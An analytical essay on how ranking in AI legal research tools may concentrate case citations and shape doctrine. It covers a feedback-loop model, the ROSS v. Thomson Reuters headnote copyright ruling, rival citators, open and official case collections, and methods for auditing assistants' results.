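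Controlled studies of people using AI for legal work have mostly measured speed and quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that cites its sources and helps people review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve their work. In a third experiment, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. None of these experiments tested how people choose among cases.

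Research on judges has a similar gap. *Man and machine* (2026), another review, covers studies of judges working with AI, but those studies concern risk-assessment tools. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend and give the judge a score, not a list of authorities.

Lawyers' accounts of their own habits are more encouraging. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant would use AI to "kickstart" research and find the right vocabulary, and would always check the citations. Participants also thought it important to do their own research outside the AI's answers, which would do more than checking citations to correct a skewed ranking. But they were describing intentions, and may not do this research under a heavy caseload. In the Irish Wikipedia trial, the articles affected citations only in the overloaded High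 Court.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI citations against law reports. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers think bad experiences teach students to check, but the reverse is also possible, because students who check more will find more fabrications. Nobody observed how often the students checked. Most of the students (71%) said they had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

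Even careful checking would only partly correct for a ranking. A lawyer who opens *Harmon* will find that the case is real and still good law, and that the assistant described it accurately. But reading *Harmon* won't lead the lawyer to *Ruiz*, which was decided seven years later. A citator might, but only if *Ruiz* cited *Harmon* and the lawyer went on to read the later cases.

A judge who receives the right precedent may not follow it. *Silicon Formalism* describes a second experiment on judges, by Klerman and Spamann, in which sympathy for a party had no influence but the judges again paid little attention to the law. If that were typical, search results would affect which cases opinions cite more than they affect who wins. But the experimental cases had no real parties and no risk of reversal on appeal.

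Vals AI has some of the material for a direct comparison, since lawyers and four AI products answered the same questions and cited sources. Its report compares their scores but not the cases they cited. Comparing the cases would still leave out the most common situation, in which a lawyer reads the AI's answer and then decides which of its cases to use.

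## Could ranking change legal doctrine over time?

Legal doctrine is the set of rules that courts have developed on a subject through their decisions. Ranking could change it through a feedback loop. A search tool lists a case near the top, lawyers cite it, a court relying on their briefs cites it too, and the court's citation helps the case rank high in the next search. A small early advantage in ranking could then last for decades.

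There is some evidence for each half of the loop in which ranking affects citations and citations affect ranking, but nobody seems to have observed the whole loop in law. The Irish Wikipedia trial showed that making a case easier to find can lead a busy court to cite it more, although it did not test ranking. Citations also affect some rankings. According to *Case law retrieval*, people at Westlaw have written that it uses citations to rank cases, and a system trained on past citations may learn to favour much-cited cases even if it isn't given citation counts. *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (2015) described much the same loop, arguing that legal search engines steer lawyers to highly ranked documents and so make them more popular. But that study mapped links between European Union legal sources and did not observe anyone searching.

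### A model with two cases

Suppose courts have cited case A 51 times and case B 49 times, and the two support some point equally well. A search tool ranks them by citation count, so A comes first. Each lawyer who needs support for the point cites one of them. A fraction f of the lawyers cite whichever case comes first. The rest read both and split evenly between them. The leader's share of new citations is

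s = f + (1 − f) ÷ 2

If f is 60%, the leader gets 80% of new citations. If f is 10%, it gets 55%.

Chance can still reverse the order. B catches up if it ever gains two more new citations than A, which happens with probability ((1 − s) ÷ s)². Once they are tied, either case is equally likely to end up ahead for good.

| Lawyers who cite whatever is first | Leader's share of new citations | Totals after 1,000 more citations at that share | Chance that B ever draws level | Chance that B ends up ahead for good |
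|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 601 to 499 | 67% | 33% |
| 30% | 65% | 701 to 399 | 29% | 14% |
| 60% | 80% | 851 to 249 | 6% | 3% |

When few lawyers follow the ranking, early luck has a greater effect on which case ends up ranked first, but the top rank gives that case a smaller advantage. In every row, the order eventually stops changing. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) proves this for any number of competing items, if a higher rank brings faster growth on average.

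The most important assumption is that citation counts decide the order. If the tool ranks opinions by how well their text matches the question, A may come first for a lawyer who types "icy steps" and B for one who types "frozen stoop", and neither case gains a self-reinforcing lead. Real systems differ in whether citation counts decide the order. In Liu and colleagues' tests, citation counts improved recall on European human rights cases, but the best weight for them on American cases was zero.

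The share of lawyers who follow the ranking matters nearly as much, and nobody has measured it. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people searching for websites, in which a popular site's advantage over a less popular one grows over time if users favour the top results strongly enough.

A better case can overtake a higher-ranked one if few enough lawyers follow the ranking. Suppose case A ranks first, but case B is better and 70% of the lawyers who read both choose it. If a fraction f of lawyers follow the ranking and the rest read both, A's share of new citations is f + 0.3(1 − f), which exceeds 50% once f passes about 29%. A would get 72% of new citations if 60% of lawyers followed the ranking, but only 37% if 10% did, and it would then soon lose first place.

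The other assumptions mostly exaggerate the effect. If 30% of lawyers used a rival tool that listed B first, A's share in the 60% example would fall from 80% to 62%. Many lawyers would also cite both cases. In the model, old cases attract citations forever, but Whalen and colleagues cite research showing that most U.S. Supreme Court decisions are most likely to be cited within a few years, and that this chance has largely disappeared by year twenty. A newer case may replace both A and B before the gap between them matters.

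### How courts cite without AI

Citations were concentrated long before AI. *The Structure and Dynamics of Modern United States Federal Case Law* (Adusumilli, Brown and colleagues, 2022) maps 11.5 million citations among 1.3 million federal opinions, most of them from 1926 to 2020. About 300,000 opinions (23%) had no citation link to any other. The most central were Supreme Court decisions, led by *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex v. Catrett*, two 1986 cases about when a judge may decide a case without a trial. They are famous largely because that question comes up constantly, which has little to do with search.

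A skewed distribution of citations doesn't prove that a feedback loop produced it. *On the formation of structure in growing networks* (2013) generated a network resembling the citations among U.S. Supreme Court decisions by having each new opinion cite random earlier ones and some of the opinions those had cited. Under this rule, much-cited cases still tend to gain more citations because more opinions cite them, even if no judge prefers them for being much cited.

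*Evolution of Common Law Systems* grouped 760,000 federal opinions from 1790 to 2024 by the 8.3 million citations between them, using software that had no information about courts or subjects. Hundreds of small clusters appeared each decade, and over 90% disappeared within twenty years. The clusters that lasted tended to have spread early across many courts. Support from a few large courts or the Supreme Court did not explain their survival.

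Most small lines of cases die out anyway, so if one disappears after lawyers adopt a new search tool, that is weak evidence against the tool. This pattern also suggests that ranking would matter most in a doctrine's first years, when a handful of citations could decide whether it becomes established. But the lines that spread early may have spread because they were sound, in which case ranking the others higher would not have saved them.

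Whalen and colleagues calculated the average age of the cases each opinion cited and how much those ages varied, dividing the standard deviation by the average. For example, a 1995 opinion that cites cases from 1990, 1988, 1987 and 1985 has an average of 7.5 years and a variation of 0.24. They called an opinion highly influential if it was among the 5% most cited in the eight years after its release. In the supreme courts of the United States, Canada and India, opinions that cited mostly recent cases, with some much older ones, were more than twice as likely as others to become highly influential. About a fifth of the 19,234 American opinions, dated 1895 to 1994, followed this pattern.

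The result held after the researchers controlled for the year, the number of citations and the importance of the cited cases. Overruling old precedents didn't explain it, and disagreement among the judges explained only a little. It is still a correlation, so it doesn't show that citing an older case makes an opinion more influential. But it is a reason to care how a tool treats a case's age. CourtListener ranks older cases lower, which makes the old part of that mix harder to find, while ranking by citation count alone favours cases that have had decades to collect citations.

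Courts had also been breaking with precedent less often. In *When Common Law Ages*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored nearly four million American opinions from 1800 to 2000. An opinion scores high if later courts cite it without citing the cases it relied on, which suggests it replaced them. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck down racial segregation in public schools, scored 0.33, and *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision whose doctrine it rejected, scored 0.03.

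The average score fell over the two centuries, most sharply in the nineteenth. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to political polarisation among judges and to the volume of precedent. Published cases more than tripled with each doubling of the population. The decline began long before computers, so a further fall now would not show that AI had caused it.

### What could change

Ranking might lead courts to cite fewer cases. If twenty decisions state the same rule and judges come to cite only three of them, the rule doesn't change. But the profession loses detail, because the other seventeen show how the rule applies to different facts, and lawyers argue by comparing facts.

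Ranking might also lead courts to treat open questions as settled sooner. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that each have some private information about how the supreme court would read the law and can also see one another's decisions. Later courts rely more on the earlier decisions and less on their own information, so they can all follow the first few into a mistake. The paper gives the example of a provision that six federal appeals courts had upheld before the U.S. Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. The model doesn't involve search, but a tool that always listed the earliest decisions first would probably speed up this herding, and one that put disagreeing decisions side by side might slow it down.

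Ranking might spread one jurisdiction's rule to others. Suppose a small state's courts have never ruled on who is liable for ice on shared steps. They may borrow a rule from any other state, and a lawyer needs only one or two decisions to support an argument. If lawyers' usual research tool lists New York's cases first because New York has more litigation and so more citations, courts in one state after another could adopt New York's rule. States borrowed from each other long before computers, so ranking would change whose rule they borrow.

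Minority lines, the decisions that answer a question differently from most courts, might disappear, and a later court could not revive one without finding it. However, *The few-get-richer* (2019) found that under a popularity ranking, a class of items can attract more clicks when it has few members than when it has many. People who want that class click on the same few items, which moves each one up the list, where undecided users also see it. Something similar could happen in law. If only two decisions support a minority rule, every lawyer arguing for it has to cite those two, while lawyers on the other side spread their citations over forty. *Ruiz*, the invented leaking-gutter case, would not benefit unless enough tenants' lawyers found it first.

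### What holds the loop back

Binding authority is the strongest restraint on ranking's influence. Trial judges who know of *Harmon* and *Ruiz* must apply both, however a tool ranks them, and a higher court can change the rule regardless of how often each case is cited. Lee and colleagues found that the U.S. Supreme Court's opinions broke with precedent more often around the 1960s and 2000s, even as state supreme courts' opinions continued to do so less. But a higher court can correct only the errors that reach it. A shared ranking would tend to make lower-court decisions agree, and Daughety and Reinganum point out that supreme courts rarely review decisions that agree with each other.

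The opposing lawyer has good reason to look for authorities the first lawyer missed. This check is weaker if both lawyers use the same tool, and absent if one side has no lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.3% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 22.3%.

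Judges and their clerks also do their own research, but it is a check on the ranking only if it differs from the lawyers' research. In a random-sample survey of federal judges, more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly (Practice Source, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*). When they don't use it, many presumably search databases that also rank their results.

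Competition between vendors should help too, since lawyers with different tools see different cases. In Mart's comparison, 40% of the cases appeared in only one of six databases. Results from AI assistants may overlap more, because many of them use language models from the same few companies.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether AI models share preferences about which papers to cite. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. The models wrote short reviews and position pieces, each citing no more than ten papers. The researchers replaced the authors' names and the dates and hid the citation counts, so the models had to judge by titles and abstracts.

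Each model's twelve most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% under random choice. These papers were largely the same across models. The best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration, so switching vendors would remove less than half of it. Eight human experts who did some of the same tasks showed no comparable preference. This comparison is weaker than the number of experts suggests, because one of them completed 41 of the 53 tasks alone.

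The papers were not court decisions, and a legal question usually makes some cases more relevant than others. The experiment more closely resembles a situation where a dozen cases would support a sentence equally well. The limit of ten citations also mattered, because in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism. A lawyer who asks an assistant for every case on a point should therefore see less favouritism than one who asks for the best three.

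### Is concentration bad?

Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict what the law will require. If every lawyer and judge finds the same few cases, a landlord can more easily learn when the law requires salting icy steps, and fewer disputes should need a judge. A column on Slaw, a Canadian legal site, accepts that some conformity in judgments is good but argues that the common law grows because judges reason in different ways.

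Talley's *Precedential Cascades* describes a more ambitious defence of convergence from economists, who argue that precedent tends towards efficient rules much as a market arrives at prices, without anyone directing it. Critics reply that judges don't suffer the consequences of inefficient rules, and that the people who litigate important questions may be unrepresentative. Ranking also weakens the market analogy, which depends on many people making their own choices. A lawyer who cites whatever comes first isn't judging independently which authority to follow.

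In a model by the economists Chen and Eraslan, binding precedent can leave society better off even if it perpetuates mistakes, because courts investigate early cases more intensively. The argument transfers poorly to ranking because it depends on courts knowing that their early decisions will bind. A judge who writes the first opinion on a question cannot know that a search tool will list it first for the next thirty years, and so has no reason to take extra care.

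If ranking concentrates citations on fewer authorities, higher courts could lose the feedback they get when lower courts resist a bad rule, as many did with the *Schwinn* rule on resale restrictions.

The law can also seem more predictable than it is. If lawyers find only *Harmon*, landlords will believe that the one-day rule protects them even when their own gutters make the ice. In practice it will, until a tenant's lawyer finds *Ruiz*. Concentration is easiest to defend when the competing cases state the same rule, or when having one rule matters more than which rule it is, as with a filing deadline. It is much harder to defend when courts still disagree and the case that came to dominate started with 51 citations to its rival's 49.

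### Citations since the arrival of AI

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the cases cited in lawyers' briefs or judges' opinions before and after AI research tools spread. The closest is Cohen-Sasson's study, which counted citations in 12,842 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) filed by people without lawyers from 2018 to 2025. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a broad category of claims under other federal statutes.

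Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, so he inferred it from the writing. He flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI text. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this test. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The flagging rate rose closely with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, which supports the method but can't confirm that any single complaint was written with AI.

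Among complaints written without a form, flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones from the same period and 3.98 for those from before ChatGPT. Among complaints on standard forms, the median was lower for flagged ones (4.44) than for unflagged ones (5.79).

More citations were not associated with more success. Among finished cases that began without a form, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Win rates did not differ significantly. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI, so this does not show that AI made their cases worse. The study counted citations to statutes and regulations along with citations to cases and did not record which cases people cited, so it cannot show whether citations became more concentrated. *Pro Se Automation*, which covers about 4.6 million federal cases,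 examines whether AI changed how many people file.

A tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) had recorded 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also found steady growth in false citations in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* also describes filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, whose author had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for statements of law and admitted not checking them. Such incidents show that some people file what the software produces, which is one condition for the feedback loop. They do not show which real cases gained or lost citations.

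Scientific papers provide the only large-scale evidence on what people cite after they start using language models, and it points away from concentration. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers before and after their first paper with signs of AI writing, using data up to June 2024. Relative to researchers who showed no such signs, the adopters went on to cite works about four and a half months newer, with 2.3% lower citation impact, and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) likewise found that AI-assisted papers cited more references on more varied topics, but cautioned that some might be only loosely relevant.

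Research on the models' own recommendations has found the opposite tendency. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) summarises this research as showing that the models broadly match human citation patterns, but with a stronger bias towards high-impact work. Both findings could be true if researchers use AI to search more widely and still choose for themselves what to cite. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that their results are not causal, since researchers who take up AI may differ from those who don't. Their data also predate the research agents that now run searches and write first drafts.

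## Who controls the ranking and the collections behind it?

If every lawyer used the same ranking, its quirks would affect every brief, so it matters how many companies can build a good one. Anyone may copy the decisions of American courts, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834) that nobody can own the copyright in its opinions. But a company also needs a complete collection that it can keep up to date, examples for training its software to find the passages that answer a question, and a citator to identify overruled cases. Records of what other lawyers opened and saved also help, as in Westlaw's brief-checking feature.

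Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have the most control over the ranking and the collections behind it. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw holds nearly every American judicial decision, with a headnote for each legal issue, according to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Thomson Reuters also owns the key numbers and the KeyCite citator, and LexisNexis owns Shepard's.

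There are fewer independent collections than there used to be. By late 2026, four companies owned the six databases that Mart compared. LexisNexis had bought Ravel, and Thomson Reuters had bought Casetext. Fastcase merged with its rival Casemaker at the end of 2020 and with vLex in 2023, and Clio, a legal technology company, acquired the combined business in 2025. Google still runs Google Scholar.

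### Training a rival on Westlaw's headnotes

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained its search engine on Westlaw's headnotes without permission. The resulting lawsuit led to the first ruling by a U.S. appeals court on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), ROSS had first asked Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, for a licence, but the company refused.

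In the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS trained its search engine. The engine took a question in ordinary language and returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, without writing anything of its own. To teach it which passages answer which questions, ROSS hired a company, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had one legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

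Suppose a Westlaw editor had summarised *Ruiz*, the invented leaking-gutter case, in a headnote about landlords who cause the ice themselves. A memo writer could turn the headnote into a question, then grade the paragraph about the gutter as "great" and one about plumbing repairs as "irrelevant". In practice, the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's program therefore learned what a good answer looks like partly from the work of West's editors, which its users never saw.

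Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. ROSS said the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money, and it closed its service in January 2021. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury, but in February 2025 he decided much of it himself. An expert for ROSS had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he wanted no expert help because he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself. He held that the headnotes and the Key Number System were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair use. He left for trial only whether some of the copyrights had expired or been registered late, according to Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025).

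The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and the court found it in the editors' decisions about which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to describe the point. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court left open whether a headnote that repeats the judge's exact words would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

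ROSS's best argument for fair use was that it used the headnotes only inside its training process. The court accepted that this was slightly different from showing them to lawyers, but called the use "minimally transformative" because both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS also argued that it had used very little, but the court replied that each headnote is a complete work. ROSS's request for an appeal put the share at 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000 (ROSS Intelligence, 2025). The court also noted that ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions, which were free, and that "ease is not a justification for copying".

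The court also found that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and that a market for licensing headnotes as training data was developing. The finding about a licensing market is hard to reconcile with ROSS's experience, since ROSS had asked to be a customer and LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026) notes that Thomson Reuters licenses its headnotes to nobody. The finding about a substitute is much stronger, because ROSS compared itself with Westlaw in its advertising and some law firms switched.

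Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes. Westlaw tells its editors to be accurate, stay generally close to the court's language, and use no more than 800 characters where possible, so two editors summarising the same sentence might write nearly the same thing. The objection is weaker where an editor had to choose which facts to include.

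### What rivals can still do

The Third Circuit did not decide whether the key numbers are protected. Bibas had sent it that question, but the court treated it as forfeited because ROSS never raised it in its briefs. Bibas's own ruling does not bind other courts. A company would still take a considerable risk by copying West's outline of topics, and a much smaller one by devising its own headings from the cases.

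The ruling on headnotes binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The court also stressed that ROSS's system was not generative. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

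The ruling removes a shortcut for developers of legal search but leaves the training method available. Free Law Project had GPT-4o write the training questions for CourtListener, and language models can now write such questions cheaply in large numbers. Thomson Reuters still has an advantage because people wrote its headnotes and linked them to the right passages. It has used those headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

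If ROSS had won, other companies could have trained on West's headnotes too, and their results might have resembled Westlaw's. The ruling pushes them towards other training data, which could make rankings more varied. That benefit would shrink if they all used the same few language models to write their training questions.

### Buying a competitor and cutting off a supplier

Two days after the ruling, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action against Thomson Reuters over its purchase of Casetext. Casetext launched an AI assistant called CoCounsel in March 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought the company later that year for $650 million. The law firm calls the purchase a "killer acquisition", meaning that a dominant company bought a competitor to shut it down. According to LawFuel, the firm alleges that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own at the time. The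 firm also accuses Thomson Reuters of closing Casetext's platform to protect Westlaw, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*.

These are one side's allegations. CoCounsel continued as a Thomson Reuters product, which many law firms are using or exploring. But lawyers lost Casetext, a separate research service with its own ranking. In Mart's test, its results were less often relevant than Westlaw's, but lawyers could use it to find cases Westlaw had missed.

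Thomson Reuters could win the copyright case and lose the antitrust case, because a company can own its headnotes and still break the law by buying a rival.

Clio and ROSS are in a dispute over the supply of court opinions. ROSS is trying to reopen and wants new decisions from its former supplier, Casemaker, whose data Clio now owns. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reports that a 2017 contract gave ROSS a permanent licence to Casemaker's collection of cases for $900,000, with updates for another $50,000 a year. In June 2026 Andrew Arruda, a co-founder of ROSS, asked Clio to resume the updates. Clio refused, and on 22 October it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it need not supply them.

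The two sides disagree about the effect of an email exchange in February 2021, when the company that then owned the data asked whether it should stop sending invoices. Arruda answered that things were "on pause for now as we fight the good fight". ROSS argues that both sides had paused the whole agreement, and that it then renewed automatically in 2023 and 2026 and runs until 2029. Clio says the emails concerned only invoices, that ROSS had stopped paying by mid-2020, and that only a signed document could change the contract. ROSS points to nine payments in 2019 and 2020, but Clio says those were for statutes and regulations under another licence.

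Clio is not trying to stop ROSS from reopening or using the cases it already has. But ROSS's feed of decisions ended in January 2021, so a search engine limited to those cases could not return *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on fair use, and could present a rule that courts have since abandoned. Nobody owns the missing decisions, but collecting them from hundreds of courts and putting them in a consistent format is ongoing work, which ROSS had paid another company to do.

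### New citators and classifications

Other companies are building their own versions of the two large publishers' case collections and citators. Filevine, which mainly sells software for managing legal work, launched a research service in 2026 with millions of American opinions and a citator. According to Ambrogi's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite With Its Own AI Case Law* (2026), vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage have also built citators in recent years.

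Filevine's citator lets a lawyer highlight a passage and ask whether later courts have undercut the rule in it. Filevine says that other tools apply their warnings to whole opinions. If a later court rejected what *Ruiz* decided about plumbing contracts, a warning on the whole opinion might discourage lawyers from citing what it says about ice, even though that part would still be good law. Filevine's chief executive, who has an interest in selling the citator, says that it performs at least as well as the leading ones.

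The established citators also make errors. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, the law librarian who studied the California Supreme Court's citations, published a comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. He examined 357 instances in which a later opinion cited an earlier one and at least one citator labelled the treatment negative. All three labelled it negative in only 53. Hellyer found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite, counting negative treatments that a citator missed, mislabelled or wrongly described. The rates would be much lower across all citations, because most citations are neutral and he chose only those that at least one citator had labelled negative.

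Filevine's product manager ran a smaller test on one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 reported opinions that had treated it negatively, Lexis listed 13, and he put the overlap at about 41%. If that is the share of all the opinions found, 12 were on both lists, so a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16 opinions and a lawyer using only Westlaw would have missed 1. One case chosen by a competitor proves little about the two services in general, but the result fits Hellyer's. A ranking that drops cases with negative treatment would return different authorities depending on its citator.

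Legora, a Swedish company that sells a legal AI platform, plans a citator and what it calls a full "ontology of law", according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*. An ontology is a structured map of concepts and how they relate, so it would serve some of the same purposes as the key numbers. Legora is also hiring a team of attorney-editors. If it succeeds, its users' searches will depend on new choices about how to divide up the law, and the old concern about digest headings will apply to those choices too.

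### Open collections

Some collections are open to anyone. Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project scanned about 40 million pages of printed American law reports and put millions of decisions online. Ravel, a start-up that LexisNexis later bought, helped pay for the scanning in return for temporary limits on bulk use, which ended in 2024. Because the project covers printed volumes, it has good coverage of older decisions but does not regularly add new ones. CourtListener collects new decisions as courts release them and offers its data to developers.

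Courts and governments also publish decisions, but some collections are incomplete or restrict how the decisions can be used. The U.S. government's free archive covered only about half of the federal trial courts in 2017. Britain's National Archives has published judgments free of charge since 2022, but analysing them in bulk by computer requires applying for a separate licence.

Open collections make it cheaper to start a rival search tool, and they would give a company like ROSS an alternative to a private feed. They do not make ranking neutral. CourtListener's staff decide how much to boost the higher courts, just as a commercial vendor's staff do. But people who dislike CourtListener's ranking can take the same opinions and rank them another way.

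### An official selection in China

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, controls its own official selection of cases. In February 2024 it opened the People's Court Case Database with several thousand cases that it had reviewed and approved, and it has added more since. Its working rules of May 2024 require judges at every level to search the database when they decide a case and to take similar cases in it into account.

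The cases are not binding precedents. A judge may use their reasoning to explain a decision, but the decision must rest on legislation or on the highest court's formal interpretations of it. If a party relies on a case from the database, the judge must respond to it in the judgment. Since 2010 the highest court has also issued a smaller set of "guiding cases" under a separate programme, and these have greater force.

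In the United States, a lawyer searches a nearly complete collection, and the ranking largely determines which cases the lawyer sees. In China, court officials do much of the selection before a judge searches. The officials' selection is public, and a lawyer can read every approved case on a subject, which is impossible with a commercial ranking of millions of cases. But a judge can fulfill the duty to search without ever seeing a sound decision that the officials left out. Outsiders also find it harder to check what is missing, because Chinese courts have published far fewer ordinary judgments since about 2021.

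That drop also makes it hard to measure whether the database has changed how judges decide cases. If a researcher compared similar judgments from before and after 2024, any difference could come from changes in which judgments the courts publish. Citations alone would be a poor measure, because Chinese judges seldom cited the guiding cases by name, and some followed them without mentioning them. Courts have a duty to answer a party who raises an approved case, and those answers should leave more evidence of the database's influence.

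### For and against commercial control

The best argument for commercial control is that editing costs money. A company has to pay people to read, summarise and classify each opinion and to record how later courts treat it, and it would have less reason to do so if rivals could copy the results. The ROSS case is evidence that this work is valuable, because ROSS had ten million free opinions and its contractors still found it easier to start from the headnotes. There is also some evidence of quality. Westlaw returned the largest share of relevant cases in Mart's comparison, and Shepard's and KeyCite made far fewer errors than BCite in Hellyer's.

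That advantage may be shrinking. Three smaller companies' products outscored lawyers in Vals AI's test, although neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. If language models can do more of the editing, companies will need copyright less to recover the cost. Legora has decided to hire editors, which suggests it does not expect models to do all of the editing.

One argument against commercial control is that it creates dependence. Customers of a research service have little say when a competitor buys it, and courts rely on private companies to make judicial decisions usable. A public collection would reduce that dependence, but an official selection like China's could give whoever chooses the cases power over judges.

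The other objection is that Thomson Reuters keeps its ranking far more secret than protecting its investment requires. It could state how much the ranking favours higher courts or frequently cited cases without disclosing any headnotes. It might fear that lawyers would misunderstand the settings or that rivals would copy them, but the settings would be of limited use to a rival without the headnotes, the key numbers and the records of what Westlaw's customers read.

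## How could the influence of ranking be audited?

An auditor who cannot see a vendor's ranking formula can still ask the assistant questions and record which cases it returns, how high they rank and how often they appear. Some audits need only an ordinary subscription, while others need the vendor to change its product for some users. The most direct test of ranking's effect on doctrine needs years of briefs and opinions. Researchers have tried most of these methods, though often outside law, and no published study seems to have applied them together to a commercial legal assistant.

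### Is the case in the collection?

The simplest audit checks the assistant's collection against court dockets, the courts' registers of filings and decisions. The auditor draws a random sample of decisions from the dockets and looks up each one in the collection. Suppose the collection holds 164 of 200 sampled decisions in prisoners' lawsuits and 196 of 200 in contract disputes. Coverage is 90% overall, but 82% for prisoners' lawsuits and 98% for contract disputes. The New Hampshire federal court's database had similarly uneven gaps, which an overall figure would have hidden.

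An assistant may be unable to find a decision that is in its collection. CourtListener's search by meaning, for example, leaves out very short decisions, which its keyword search can find. The auditor should therefore also ask the assistant about each sampled decision by name. If the assistant finds it, that shows only that the decision can come up, not that it ever does for a lawyer who doesn't know its name. If a decision is missing, the audit can't show that any court would have cited it.

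### Asking several assistants the same question

An auditor can compare assistants by asking them identical questions and measuring how far their lists of cases overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number of different cases across both. If two assistants cite four cases each and have two in common, they cite six different cases, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap accounts for it by comparing the first result on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, giving the early comparisons the most weight.

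The assistants being compared should choose from the same cases, or auditors will mistake differences in coverage for effects of ranking. Vendors seldom disclose exactly what their databases hold, so Mart limited her searches to particular jurisdictions.

An audit needs to run each question on each assistant more than once. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a February 2025 comparison in which three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI. All three products gave the right deadline for a type of appeal, but Vincent cited different cases from the other two. When the librarians asked whether employees can sue under a new California law on leave after a reproductive loss, Vincent answered yes, while the other two found no such right. One librarian pointed out that the same system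 gives a slightly different answer each time, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from chance.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, measured the chance variation between runs. They put 32 German-language questions, mostly on consumer topics, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode up to ten times, and compared runs no more than 24 hours apart. Two runs of the same question on the same service had an average source similarity between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the topic. The average was 0.23 for ChatGPT and 0.51 for Gemini. If an auditor asked ChatGPT and Gemini the same question once and found a similarity of 0.25, that would be no evidence that they search differently, because two ChatGPT runs differ by as much on average.

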